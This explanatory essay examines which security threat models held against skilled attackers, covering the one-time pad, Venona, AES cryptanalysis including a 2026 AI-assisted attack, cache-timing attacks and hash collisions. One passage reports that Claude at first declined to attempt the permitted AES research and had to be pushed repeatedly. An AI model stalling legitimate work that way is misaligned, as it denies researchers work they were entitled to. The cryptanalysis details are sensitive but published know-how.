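# Security threat models that held up against skilled attackers, and whether any AI system could have one

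## What it means for a threat model to hold

Computer security is the work of keeping a system doing what its owners intend while other people try to make it do something else. Practitioners usually divide this goal into confidentiality (outsiders cannot read what they should not), integrity (they cannot alter it) and availability (they cannot stop others from using it). No system meets these goals against every conceivable attacker, so a serious claim of security comes with a threat model, which is a statement of what the system protects, what the attacker can see, touch and compute, and what the defenders assume or leave out. The designers of a bank card might plan for a thief who has the card and a laboratory for taking it apart, but leave out one who watches the owner enter the PIN.

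Skilled attackers get past most threat models. In *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024), Böhme recounts that one contestant at the 2024 Pwn2Own hacking contest, Manfred Paul, demonstrated working attacks on Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge. Chrome alone has about 3.5 billion users, and Google's red team (skilled people who attack a system to test it) is reputed to be the best in the world. Böhme concludes that everyone should assume that any sufficiently large piece of software has exploitable flaws.

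A few systems have done far better. Cryptographers have publicly attacked the cipher AES since 1998, and it remains in use. The operating-system kernel seL4 comes with a mathematical proof, some devices have held up by accepting very little input, and one games console went unbroken for twelve years. Calling all of these "secure" hides which attacks each one had to withstand and who attempted them.

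### Listing attacks, or limiting the attacker

Defenders can write a threat model in two ways. One is an attack list, which pairs each known technique with a defense. Antivirus software works this way. The vendor collects malicious programs, finds a recognizable pattern in each, and ships the patterns to customers, whose machines then refuse to run anything that matches. Ranum (2005), in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, called this habit "Enumerating Badness." A typical antivirus package at the time could recognize more than 75,000 viruses, while Ranum's own computer had about 30 legitimate programs. Industry analysts counted between 200 and 700 new threats a month. Since a vendor can describe a virus only after somebody has caught it, the list is always behind. Ranum suggested listing the 30 legitimate programs instead and blocking everything else.

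The alternative is a capability bound, in which the defenders limit what the attacker can access or compute and claim security against anything done within that limit. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) gives the example of random passwords longer than forty characters. Even forty lower-case letters allow about 4 × 10^56 combinations. A machine making a trillion guesses a second since the Big Bang would have tried about a billionth of a billionth of a billionth of them. The defender does not need to know which guessing software the attacker runs, or what someone will invent next year, because a random password has no pattern for better software to exploit. The claim assumes that the attacker can only guess, and only at a limited rate, so it does not cover a thief who steals the password by luring its owner to a fake login page.

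A bound on attackers' capabilities is a stronger kind of claim than a list of attacks, because it relies on defenders knowing the attackers' means rather than their ideas, and means tend to change more slowly and are easier to measure. The bound can still be wrong or be about the wrong thing.

Böhme points out that some attacks fall inside a threat model, some fall outside it, and some never occur to anyone. In 2018 Google gave Android users Markup, a tool for cropping images. Five years later researchers found that the cropped part stayed in the file, so someone who cropped a credit card number out of a picture before sharing it had shared the number too. The tool's requirements didn't include "cropping deletes the data", and nobody had weighed that risk and accepted it. This difference between what people formally stated and what they wanted is usually called a specification gap, and a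 capability bound doesn't protect against it.

### Held, bypassed, broken

Three words can replace "secure". A threat model *held* if no attack it covered succeeded. Attackers *bypassed* it if they used something it left out, which is what Herley means by an attacker who "steps outside" the model. They *broke* it if an attack it covered succeeded.

In the forty-letter password example, the fake login page is a bypass. But if the website's error message reveals how many of the leading characters are right, an attacker can find each letter in turn in at most 26 tries, and the whole password in at most 1,040. This attacker only guesses, and stays far under the limit on guessing speed, so the claim is broken.

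A defender can abuse this distinction by leaving so much out of the threat model that every defeat can be called a bypass. So saying that a model held means little without also saying how much it covered and whether people could keep to its assumptions in practice.

Herley points out that one successful attack shows a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because a successful attack may not have happened yet. Herley mentions using a password of six lower-case letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. There are about 309 million such passwords, and an ordinary computer can try them all. Those fifteen years are poor evidence that the password was strong, because it is quite possible that nobody tried to guess it.

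A successful attack can refute the claim that "these measures are enough." It can also show that a capability bound wrongly assumed attackers could not do something. But if defenders overestimate what attackers can do, they spend too much on defense and no event ever corrects them. When many capable people have tried and failed to refute a claim, it deserves some confidence, though that confidence is always provisional.

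Good evidence that a threat model held requires a written claim from before the attacks began. Otherwise, the defenders can change what the model covers afterwards. The attackers need skill, time and a reason to succeed, such as money, reputation or a state's orders. There also needs to be a record of the results, including attacks that got partway.

Defenders have long been tempted to judge their systems without testing them against skilled attackers. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist teaching in Paris, complained that French professors were recommending ciphers for use in war that a moderately experienced codebreaker would break in under an hour. He attributed much of this overconfidence to the closing of the *cabinets noirs*, the state offices that had intercepted and deciphered mail. After they closed, the study of codebreaking declined, and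 people mistook weak ciphers for strong ones.

### What stays secret and what needs trust

The same article contains the rule that made modern threat models possible. Kerckhoffs required that a military cipher not depend on the secrecy of its design, and that it could fall into enemy hands without inconvenience, because too many people hold the tables, dictionaries and devices, and any skirmish might lose one to the enemy. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form of the rule, which is that security must lie only in the choice of keys, and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened it to "the enemy knows the system". Under this principle, designers assume that the attacker knows nearly everything from the start. The owners keep only a short key secret, which they can replace after a loss, and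 any skilled stranger can try to break the public design.

A secret key is no use if the machine that handles it is faulty. The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for a system's security to hold. *Trusted computing base (TCB)*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, includes any hardware, firmware or software that helps enforce the security policy. Designers want this set to be small because a flaw inside it can undo all of the system's security, unlike a flaw elsewhere. Since the early 1970s, builders of military systems have asked that the part checking each access be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough for people to analyze completely.

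Formal verification examines that part more thoroughly than testing can. It produces a machine-checked proof that a system meets a written specification, and the proof can cover every input rather than only those somebody tried. But Böhme stresses that such a proof guarantees only that particular properties hold in a particular model of the system, if particular assumptions are true. The Spectre attack, which infers secrets from small differences in a program's running time, bypassed (in the sense above) seL4's proof of confidentiality because the proof did not cover timing.

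### The one-time pad

The capability bound for the one-time pad, a cipher simple enough to work by hand, sets no limit on what the attacker can compute. Shannon analyzed the cipher in a classified 1945 report and published the result in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). Diffie (2015) traces Shannon's information theory to the same report.

Suppose the message is the hour of an attack, DAWN. The sender and receiver already share a key of four letters, each picked at random, such as QJTE. The sender numbers the alphabet from A = 0 to Z = 25, adds the key to the message letter by letter, and subtracts 26 from any sum above 25.

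| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | D (3) | A (0) | W (22) | N (13) |
| Key | Q (16) | J (9) | T (19) | E (4) |
| Sum, less 26 if needed | 19 | 9 | 15 | 17 |
| Ciphertext | T | J | P | R |

The receiver subtracts the key from TJPR and gets DAWN back. An eavesdropper has TJPR and, by Kerckhoffs's principle, knows the whole procedure. What can the eavesdropper rule out?

| Candidate message | Key that would have produced TJPR |
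|---|---|
| DAWN | QJTE |
| DUSK | QPXH |
| NOON | GVBE |

An attacker who intercepts TJPR can't learn which four-letter message was sent. For every four-letter string, exactly one key turns it into TJPR, and all 26^4 = 456,976 keys were equally likely. Trying every key therefore produces every four-letter string once, with no way to tell which is the true message, and a faster computer would only produce the same list sooner.

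Shannon's definition of perfect secrecy makes this exact. Write M for the message and C for the ciphertext. A cipher has perfect secrecy if, for every message m and every ciphertext c that can occur,

P(M = m | C = c) = P(M = m).

In words, seeing the ciphertext does not change the probability of any message. The pad meets this definition because exactly one of the 26^4 equally likely keys turns a given message m into c, so P(C = c | M = m) is 1/26^4 for every m. Since the ciphertext is equally likely under every message, Bayes's rule leaves the eavesdropper's probabilities unchanged. An eavesdropper who thought a dawn attack 70 percent likely from watching the roads should still think it 70 percent likely after seeing the ciphertext.

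The proof makes four assumptions: the key is random, with every key equally likely; it is at least as long as the message; it stays secret; and its owners use it only once. If the key were shorter than the message, there would be fewer keys than possible messages, so an attacker could decrypt the ciphertext under every key and rule out the messages that never appeared.

The theorem covers only whether an attacker can read the message. An attacker who has guessed that TJPR stands for DAWN, and who can tamper with the telegram, can change it to TDLO, which the receiver will decrypt as DUSK. The attacker can do this without being given the key. The pad also doesn't hide that a message exists or how long it is.

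Almost nobody uses one-time pads, because they need keys as long as all the traffic they protect, and such keys are hard to make and deliver. The designers of practical ciphers such as AES claim only computational security, which is weaker. Stinson's textbook *Cryptography* (1995) calls a cipher computationally secure if the best possible attack needs at least N operations, where N is some very large number, and adds that nobody has proved any practical cipher secure in this sense. Confidence in these ciphers therefore has to come from the record of attempts to break them.

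### Venona

The Soviet Union was using one-time pads before Shannon's proof appeared. During the Second World War, its diplomats, trade officials and spies in the United States sent telegrams over commercial cable lines, and the US Army kept copies. On 1 February 1943, Army codebreakers at Arlington Hall, in Virginia, began a small program, later known as Venona, to see whether they could read the telegrams.

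Cecil Phillips, one of those codebreakers, described the system in an inset to Benson and Warner's *Venona* (1996). A Soviet clerk looked up each word or common phrase in a codebook and replaced it with a four-digit number. The clerk then added random digits from a pad page, digit by digit, as in the DAWN example but with ten digits in place of 26 letters. Each page held sixty groups of five digits. The pads traveled to the missions in sealed packets.

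The designers had followed Kerckhoffs's lesson. In June 1941 Finnish troops captured a scorched codebook at a Soviet consulate, and Moscow soon learned that the Germans were trying to exploit it. The KGB kept the codebook in use until late 1943, which was reasonable in theory because the security depended on the random digits, not on keeping the codebook secret.

The fault was in how the pads were printed. For a few months in early 1942, the KGB's cryptographic center made duplicate copies of more than 35,000 pad pages and bound them into separate pads. Nobody knows quite why, but Hatch (2022), in *Venona*, suggests wartime pressure as the German armies approached Moscow. The copies went to different users, often under different page numbers, so a clerk in New York could follow every rule, use each page once, and still encrypt with digits that a trade official was using elsewhere.

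Reusing the key is fatal. Suppose another office uses QJTE to encrypt RAIN, producing HJBR. An eavesdropper who subtracts HJBR from TJPR gets 12, 0, 14, 0. The key cancels out because it was used in both, leaving only the difference between the two messages. The eavesdropper can now check guesses. If the first message is DAWN, the second must be RAIN, which is a word. Guessing DUSK gives RUEK, and guessing NOON gives BOAN, neither of which is a word. With four letters, a few wrong pairs might pass by luck, but that becomes very unlikely across a full page of text.

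The codebreakers had a harder task than this, because the random digits concealed code numbers instead of words, and they first had to find the matching pages among thousands of telegrams. In autumn 1943 Lieutenant Richard Hallock, an archaeologist in peacetime, found signs of duplicate pages in the trade messages. Some people thought that using a page twice gave codebreakers too little to work with, but Hallock and colleagues carried on. In November 1944 a team including Phillips, Genevieve Feinstein and Lucille Campbell broke into another system, which turned out to be the KGB's. Meredith Gardner then rebuilt the codebook by analysis, without having seen a copy. On 20 December 1946 Gardner read a two-year-old message that listed leading scientists of the atomic bomb project.

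According to Benson's *The Venona Story*, the Americans read 1.8 percent of the KGB's messages from New York to Moscow for 1942, 15 percent for 1943 and 49 percent for 1944. Benson attributes the rise to duplicate pad pages, which very few messages used in 1942, more used in 1943, and still more used in 1944. A new and easier codebook also contributed to the 1944 figure. The 1942 and 1943 messages shared a codebook, so comparing those two years isolates the effect of the pads fairly well, and the success rate still rose about eightfold.

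The codebreakers could not read passages encrypted with a page the Soviets had used only once. The published translations mark these passages "unrecoverable", and Benson explains that no cryptanalyst could ever have solved them. The program ran from 1943 until 1 October 1980. It had some of the best codebreakers alive, a superpower's motive to read the messages and, toward the end, far better computers than anyone had in 1943. It is hard to think of a tougher test for a threat model, and this one held within its assumptions.

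The Americans could not break the system used for the Soviet telegrams of 1939 to 1941, but they could still count the messages. In 1940 Soviet military intelligence sent an estimated 992 messages from New York, compared with 335 from the KGB. Benson infers that military intelligence was probably the more active of the two at the time. Perfect secrecy covers only the contents of a message, so counting messages bypassed it without any cryptanalysis.

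Reading the telegrams was also a bypass by the standard of Shannon's theorem, because the attackers exploited a failed assumption and the theorem itself still held. The verdict has to be harsher if the standard is Moscow's goal of keeping its spies hidden. The printing plant was as much a part of the trusted computing base as the random digits were, and evidently nobody was checking its output for copies. Soviet agents eventually tipped Moscow off, but by then the missions had used up most of the duplicate pages, and the Americans already had the telegrams.

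The designers of those pads didn't have to predict Hallock's methods, Gardner's, or the computers of 1980, because a page used only once was safe from all of them. They did have to foresee a much more mundane problem, that a factory under pressure might print the same page twice, and they failed to. We can ask of every system that has lasted against skilled attackers whether its defenders foresaw the attacks or made it unnecessary to foresee them.

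## AES, a cipher attacked in public since 1998

A practical cipher uses one short key for a lot of traffic, so Shannon's theorem doesn't cover it, and its users trust that nobody will find a way to work out the key. Most of the world trusts the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in this way. It encrypts most web traffic, and the US government has allowed it for classified documents since 2003.

In 1997 NIST asked cryptographers to propose a replacement for the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher from the 1970s with 56-bit keys. Those keys were already too short, and in July 1998 a purpose-built machine found one in 56 hours. IBM had designed DES with advice from the National Security Agency and kept some of its reasoning secret, so people suspected a back door for years. NIST ran the new competition in public, publishing fifteen entries in 1998 and inviting everyone to attack them, including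 the entrants, who had the most to gain from breaking a rival's cipher. Cryptographers broke one entry, Deutsche Telekom's MAGENTA, at the conference where its designers presented it.

NIST picked five finalists in 1999 and in October 2000 chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. It became the AES standard the next year. By then several designers of Twofish, a rival finalist, had helped develop an attack on a version of Rijndael with seven rounds instead of ten. *Revisiting the Transferability of Chosen- to Known-plaintext Attacks* (Sun, List and Zhang, 2026) lists the attack's data requirement as 2^128 − 2^119 chosen messages, nearly every possible message block.

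### One round, step by step

AES-128, the version with a 128-bit key, encrypts sixteen bytes at a time. It arranges them in a four-by-four grid and puts the grid through ten rounds of four steps each:

1. SubBytes: replace every byte with its entry in a fixed table of 256 bytes, the S-box.
2. ShiftRows: leave the first row alone and rotate the second by one place, the third by two and the fourth by three. The four bytes of any column land in four different columns.
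3. MixColumns: multiply each column by a fixed matrix, so that each of its four new bytes depends on all four old ones.
4. AddRoundKey: combine the grid with sixteen bytes of key material by XOR, which compares two bits and gives 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ.

AES applies one extra AddRoundKey before the first round and omits MixColumns from the last round. A separate procedure, the key schedule, expands the 128-bit key into the eleven round keys. AES-192 and AES-256 have longer keys and use twelve and fourteen rounds.

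The steps depend on each other. Without the S-box, the cipher would be linear, and an attacker could find the key by solving simultaneous equations. Without ShiftRows, it would be four small ciphers, one for each column. Together, the steps spread any change quickly. If two messages differ in one byte, they differ in four bytes after one round and usually in all sixteen after two.

### What the attacker may do

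Cryptographers judge AES against an attacker who can choose any messages, have them encrypted under one secret key, and see the results. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes this chosen-plaintext model as the most common assumption for ciphers of this kind. An attack counts if it finds the key with less work than trying every key.

This is a capability bound. It doesn't limit the attacker's cleverness, and it allows more access than most real eavesdroppers have, since few can choose what their victims encrypt. But the attacker sees only the cipher's inputs and outputs, and all the messages use the same key.

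Finding an AES-128 key by trying every possibility takes up to 2^128 trials, or about 3.4 × 10^38. An attacker with a billion machines, each testing a trillion keys a second, could try every DES key in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Trying every AES-128 key would take the same machines about 11 billion years, which is most of the age of the universe.

Nobody has proved that a shortcut doesn't exist. Daemen and Rijmen could prove something narrower, about the most powerful general technique of the time.

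### Counting active S-boxes

The technique is differential cryptanalysis, which Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published in 1990. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and tries to predict how the difference will change from round to round. Only the S-box makes this prediction uncertain. ShiftRows just moves the difference, MixColumns changes it in a way anyone can calculate, and the round key cancels out because the victim XORs the same key into both messages.

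An S-box is *active* if its two inputs differ. For any given input and output differences of an active AES S-box, only 0, 2 or 4 of the 256 possible inputs produce that output difference. A prediction of the output difference is therefore correct with probability at most 4/256, or 2^-6. *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* (Nasr and Carlini, 2026) also relies on this property for its attack.

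A *trail* is a complete prediction, giving the exact difference in every byte after every step. If the rounds behave independently, its probability is the product of the probabilities at all the active S-boxes. The designers therefore wanted to make it impossible to have only a few. They chose the MixColumns matrix so that whenever a column contains a difference, the number of differing bytes going in plus the number coming out is at least five. The rest is counting:

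- Let A be the number of columns that contain a difference in the first round's MixColumns. The differing bytes that go in come from active S-boxes in round one, and those that come out go to active S-boxes in round two. That makes at least 5A active S-boxes in the first two rounds.
- Let B be the same number for the third round's MixColumns. Rounds three and four then have at least 5B.
- Now take any column with a difference in the second round's MixColumns, with p differing bytes going in and q coming out, so p + q is at least five. ShiftRows collected the p bytes from p different columns, so A is at least p. The next ShiftRows will send the q bytes to q different columns, so B is at least q.
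- Therefore A + B is at least five, and four rounds contain at least 5 × 5 = 25 active S-boxes.

Any trail over four rounds therefore has probability at most (2^-6)^25 = 2^-150. For any chosen difference there are 2^127 pairs of message blocks, so even an attacker who had all of them would expect 2^-23 pairs to follow the trail, which is about a one in eight million chance of seeing it happen once. A similar count applies to linear cryptanalysis, a technique from 1993.

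The proof covers every possible differential trail, which is much more than an antivirus vendor can do for a family of viruses. But it addresses only one technique on a list of attacks, and it doesn't cover even looser versions of that technique. An attacker can predict which bytes will differ without predicting by how much. The smallest pattern the proof allows has 1, 4, 16 and then 4 active S-boxes. If the attacker ignores the exact values, that pattern occurs and ends in a single differing byte with probability about 2^-120 instead of 2^-150. The attacker can also use many starting differences at once, since a well-chosen batch of 2^32 messages contains about 2^63 useful pairs. Orr Dunkelman, Nathan Keller and Shamir built a seven-round attack on this pattern in 2010.

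Daemen and Rijmen expected surprises of this kind. In the document they submitted to NIST, they reported finding no shortcut against more than six rounds of the 128-bit version, and they added four more as a margin. The margin isn't specific to any one attack, and some of the techniques it has since had to cover didn't exist in 1998. A list in the model transcript that Anthropic (2026) released dates the boomerang attack to 1999 and the division property to 2015.

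### The attack record

Most of the progress since 2000 has come from meet-in-the-middle attacks, each building on earlier ones. In 2008 Hüseyin Demirci and Ali Aydın Selçuk considered 256 messages that differ only in one byte, and looked at one byte of each result after four rounds, which gives a sequence of 256 bytes. There are 2^2048 possible sequences of that length, but they showed that AES can produce at most 2^200 of them. An attacker can list those in a table, guess a few bytes of key at each end of the cipher, use them to strip off the outer rounds, and check whether the sequence in the middle is in the table. If it isn't, the guess was wrong.

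A table with 2^200 entries is useless against a 128-bit key, because trying every key is faster. The 2010 attack cut the table to 2^127 entries. Jean, Derbez and Fouque announced a much better version of the attack in *Improved Key Recovery Attacks on Reduced-Round AES in the Single-Key Setting* (2012) and published it in full the next year.

| Year | Attack | Rounds | Chosen messages | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
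| 2000 | Rival designers and colleagues | 7 of 10 | 2^128 − 2^119 | 2^128 − 2^119 |
| 2008 | Demirci and Selçuk | 7 of 14 (AES-256) | at most 2^32 | over 2^200 |
| 2010 | Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir | 7 of 10 | 2^116 | 2^116 |
| 2011 | Biclique | 10 of 10 | 2^88 | 2^126.1 |
| 2013 | Jean and colleagues | 7 of 10 | 2^105 | 2^99 |
| 2026 | Nasr and Carlini | 7 of 10 | 2^105 | 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 |

As the table's third column shows, attackers reached seven rounds of AES-128 before NIST had chosen the cipher. In the 26 years since, they have greatly reduced the resources the seven-round attack needs, but the only attack on more rounds that beats trying every key is the biclique attack, and its advantage is slight. The versions with longer keys have a similar record. The best attacks in Sun and colleagues' tables reach nine of twelve rounds for AES-192 and nine of fourteen for AES-256.

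*Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES* (Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger, 2011) describes the one attack on all ten rounds. The attacker still searches all the keys, but sorts them into groups whose members share much of their computation and does the shared part once per group. This reduces the work from 2^128 to 2^126.1, a factor of about 3.7, so the billion machines would need about 3 billion years instead of 11 billion.

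Daemen and Rijmen had written that they expected exhaustive search to be the most efficient way of recovering an AES key. Read literally, that claim is false, because the attack by Bogdanov and colleagues is faster and falls within the model. Bogdanov and colleagues also wrote that their attack doesn't threaten the practical use of AES in any way. The original claim left no room for error, and a weaker claim of 2^120 would still be right today.

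### The 2026 attack

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an improvement to the 2013 attack. The original attack required guessing several bytes of the key, and Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a way to avoid guessing one of them.

The saving comes from the S-box, whose table looks random but has a short formula. Bytes can be added (by XOR) and multiplied under rules that give every byte except zero an inverse. The S-box takes the inverse 1/t of a byte t, applies a fixed linear map L, and XORs the result with the constant 99.

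Take the 256 messages again, and let a_0, a_1, a_2 and so on be the values of the byte in the middle of the cipher. Whoever builds the table can calculate the differences d_i = a_0 ⊕ a_i, where ⊕ means XOR. The attacker, working backward from the encrypted messages, reaches v_i = S(a_i) ⊕ k, where k is an unknown key byte. In 2013 the only way forward was to try all 256 values of k. But XORing two of the v's removes k, and it also removes the constant 99:

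v_0 ⊕ v_i = S(a_0) ⊕ S(a_i) = L(1/a_0 ⊕ 1/a_i)

The attacker can undo L, since everyone knows it, and then take the inverse of what remains. Writing s for the unknown byte a_0 and g_i for the result, a few lines of algebra give

g_i = s²/d_i ⊕ s.

So the attacker's list of g's is the table-builder's list of 1/d's, multiplied by one unknown number and shifted by another. Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures are related in the same way. Someone who didn't know the conversion rule could still tell that 10, 20 and 40 on one thermometer might match 50, 68 and 104 on the other, because in both lists the second gap is twice the first. Claude's "Möbius bridge" is a similar fingerprint. It has the same value whatever s is, so the attacker can look it up without guessing k.

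The two lists are also in different orders, so the fingerprint has to ignore order as well, and calculating it then takes many operations. The obvious method needs about 2^19 per guess, which brings the whole attack to 2^99.7, slightly worse than in 2013. Most of the remaining work went into reducing the operations needed for the fingerprint. One set of shortcuts brings the total to 2^91.4, and a second, which depends more on how one weights the operations, brings it to 2^89.3.

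For the imaginary billion machines, this cuts the calculation from twenty years to between 9 and 38 days. The attacker would still need 2^105 chosen messages encrypted under one key. *An improved attack on 7-round AES*, a walkthrough of the result, estimates that transmitting them at a terabyte a second would take about 20 trillion years. Nasr and Carlini also worked out a version that balances messages, work and memory, and by that measure the best attack went from 2^99 to 2^96.3. This improvement of about six and a half times is probably a fairer figure than the 200 to 800 times in Anthropic's announcement.

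The trick also can't be repeated on the other key bytes, because each of them passes through MixColumns before reaching the middle of the cipher. MixColumns blends four bytes together, which destroys the simple relation between the lists.

### Checking an attack that nobody can run

Nasr and Carlini couldn't carry out the full attack, so they ran two easier tests. They first ran every step against a miniature AES with a 24-bit key and recovered the key in all eight trials. They then ran the attack against real seven-round AES-128 with two shortcuts. They gave the program the one table entry that should match, instead of building a table of 2^88 entries, and they used their knowledge of the key to find the rare pair of messages that the attack depends on. The program recovered all fifty keys they tested.

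These trials show that the right guess produces a match. The attack would still fail if wrong guesses matched too often, so Nasr and Carlini tried all 2^32 values of four key bytes for one random key, and only the correct one matched. They also have a machine-checked proof that false matches are extremely rare. The proof assumes that wrong guesses give uniformly random values, which nobody has proved, and it covers the full fingerprint, while the attack stores only thirteen bytes of it. They acknowledge that their count of false matches rests on the measurements.

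Finally, they timed both attacks on the same computer. From the timings, they extrapolated that the new attack was about 360 times faster than the 2013 attack as published, but only about 115 times faster after they sped up the old attack with the same programming tricks.

Claude took about a week and roughly $100,000 of computing to produce the attack. The two researchers, who are not specialists in cryptography, then spent nearly a month convincing themselves it was right. They sent a draft to Dunkelman, Keller, Shamir, Derbez and Jean, among others, so most of the people behind the 2010 and 2013 attacks had a chance to object.

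At first Claude wouldn't try. It said there was nothing easy to find in "the most-studied block cipher in existence", and Anthropic's researcher had to keep telling it to look for something new. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) calls this habit "authority hallucination", in which models give up whenever the published literature describes a route as blocked. Human experts may well do this too. One day after Anthropic's announcement, Bao, Guo and colleagues (2026) submitted *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES* to a preprint server. They used a closely related property of the inverse to speed up the same 2013 attack, and were surprised that nobody had examined the property's usefulness for this kind of attack before.

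A record of going unbroken is weaker evidence of security when few people have tried to break the system. Herley's six-letter password went unbroken for fifteen years, quite possibly because nobody tried it. AES has received far more scrutiny, but even there a usable shortcut in a famous formula went unnoticed for thirteen years after 2013, partly because people weren't looking.

### What cryptographers made of it

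Nobody considered the attack a threat. In a post to a cryptography mailing list, *Anthropic A.I. Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms*, Callas (2026) called it a real result but no big deal, and doubted that a human could have gotten it published. The preprint from Bao and colleagues suggests that doubt was too harsh, since four academics thought a similar idea worth writing up.

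In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, the cryptographer Aumasson (2026) was more impressed, because new results on AES are rare, but thought it might be more significant that Claude found nothing stronger. Aumasson argues that ciphers like AES have no mathematical structure for an attacker to exploit, and that decades of work have already explored the differential techniques that remain. The Möbius bridge does exploit a neat piece of algebra, but that algebra survives only as far as the next MixColumns, so the bridge is a weaker counterexample than it first appears. Aumasson also predicted that language models won't break any established scheme, but that was before December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI reported weaknesses in some deployed cryptography without naming the algorithms.

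Other results from 2026 also stop at seven rounds or fewer. In May, *Key-Independent Secret-Key Distinguisher for 7-Round AES* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) and *Related-Differential Distinguishers on up to 7 Rounds of AES* (Yan, Tan and Qi, 2026) gave ways to tell seven-round AES apart from a random scrambling of blocks, which is easier than finding the key. For an attacker who sees only random messages and can't choose them, the best attack had reached six rounds for more than a decade. In August, Sun and colleagues extended it to seven, with 2^116.5 messages and 2^118.1 work. In September, *Polytopic Sieving* (Kölbl, 2026) reduced the data needed for a practical attack on four rounds.

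### Related keys

Callas also cited from memory an attack that reduces the work of breaking the full AES-256 to about 2^100. Such an attack exists, but it assumes a different threat model, in which the attacker sees messages encrypted under four different keys and knows how the keys differ, though not what they are. In 2009 Alex Biryukov and Dmitry Khovratovich showed that this attacker could recover an AES-256 key with about 2^99.5 work and a similar amount of data, and an AES-192 key with about 2^176 work.

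The count of active S-boxes relied on the round key dropping out when two messages are compared, which happens only if both are encrypted under the same key. If the keys differ, the attacker can use a difference in the round key to cancel a difference in the grid, which keeps most of the S-boxes inactive for many rounds. The versions with longer keys are more vulnerable because their key schedules mix the key more slowly. Nobody has found such an attack on the full AES-128, so under these rules the version with the longest key is weaker than the one with the shortest.

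For most users this is a bypass, because programs normally choose keys at random and an attacker has no way to obtain related ones. But Daemen and Rijmen had claimed more than most users need. In their submission, they aimed to make Rijndael "K-secure", meaning that no attack should work better on it than on most possible ciphers of the same size. They explicitly included attackers who know or choose relations between keys, and named related-key attacks as a weakness that would disqualify a cipher. By that standard, Biryukov and Khovratovich broke AES-192 and AES-256.

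The difference can matter when engineers use a cipher for something other than encryption. Microsoft's first Xbox used a small cipher called TEA to check that nobody had altered its startup code. Different TEA keys can be equivalent, which let hackers change the code without changing the result of the check.

People also build such checks, called hash functions, from AES. A hash function has no secret key, so the attacker knows or controls everything and wins by finding two inputs with the same output. In November 2026 Liu and colleagues reported that their AI agents had found such a pair for a hash function built on seven-round AES-128, in 9.17 seconds on a laptop. The best known method for recovering a secret key from the same seven rounds takes at least 2^89 operations. The AES record supports confidence in AES for keeping secrets under a random key, but much less confidence in its other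 uses.

### Keys read from the cache

The attacker in the standard model sees messages and their encryptions. A real attacker may also have a clock.

To save time, AES programs of the early 2000s looked up the combined result of SubBytes and MixColumns in tables in memory instead of calculating it. In the first round, the table position they read was the message byte XOR the key byte. Processors keep recently used memory in a small, fast cache, which they load in lines of typically 64 bytes, enough for sixteen table entries. Another program on the same computer can fill the cache with its own data, wait for an encryption, and time how long reading it back takes. Slow reads show which lines the AES program pushed out, and so which parts of the table it used.

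Suppose a message byte is 52 in hexadecimal and the spying program finds that AES read somewhere between positions B0 and BF. The first digit of the key byte must then be 5 XOR B, which is E. The program needs many encryptions to separate one lookup from the others. Finding the first digit of all sixteen key bytes gives half the key, and the lookups in the second round give the rest.

In 2005 Dag Arne Osvik, Shamir and Eran Tromer used this method on Linux's disk encryption and recovered the full key from 65 milliseconds of measurements. The same year Daniel Bernstein recovered an AES key from a server program on another computer by measuring only how long the program took to respond. Both attacks bypassed the 25 active S-boxes and the spare rounds, so adding more rounds would not have made either attack harder.

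These attacks bypassed the mathematical threat model, which left timing out. In its October 2000 report on why it chose Rijndael, NIST did consider which operations might leak information through timing, but it wrongly classed table lookups as not vulnerable.

The fix was to make encryption take the same time whatever the key. Since about 2010, most desktop and server processors have had hardware instructions that carry out a whole AES round in the same time for every input, and programmers can get the same effect in software by avoiding lookup tables. Anyone still running the old table-based code on a shared machine is exposed to timing attacks, even though nobody has come close to breaking the cipher itself in practice.

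## Which other ciphers, hashes and signatures lasted and which fell

AES is a biased sample. NIST picked it after two years of public attacks had eliminated weaker entries, and people study its record because it remains unbroken. The schemes that lost give a better idea of how often cryptographers get a threat model right.

| Scheme | Purpose | Introduced | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | encryption and signatures | 1977 | small keys fell gradually, large ones held |
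| Triple DES | encryption | late 1970s | held, within a limit on data |
| MD5 | hashing | 1992 | broken in 2004 |
| SHA-1 | hashing | 1995 | broken on paper in 2005, in practice in 2017 |
| SHA-2 | hashing | 2001 | held |
| Rainbow | signatures | 2005 | broken in 2022 |
| ChaCha20 | encryption | 2008 | held |
| SIKE | key exchange | 2011 | broken in 2022 |
| HAWK | signatures | 2022 | broken in 2026 |

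### MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-2

A hash function condenses a file of any length into a short digest. People sign the digest instead of the file, so anyone who finds two files with the same digest (a collision) can get a harmless file signed and then swap in the other one. Collisions must exist, because there are more files than digests. The security claim is that nobody can find one faster than by trying files at random. For an n-bit digest, that takes about 2^(n/2) tries, since each new file might match any earlier one. MD5 has a 128-bit digest, so finding a collision this way takes about 2^64 tries.

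Ron Rivest published MD5 in 1992. Four years later Hans Dobbertin found a collision in its core component, though only from a nonstandard starting point. In August 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and three colleagues presented collisions for the whole function. Each had taken about an hour to find on a large IBM server.

Wang's team used differential cryptanalysis. Unlike attackers on a cipher, they could see every intermediate value, because a hash has no secret key. They could therefore adjust the messages until the early steps of the differential trail were certain to work, which left only the later steps to chance.

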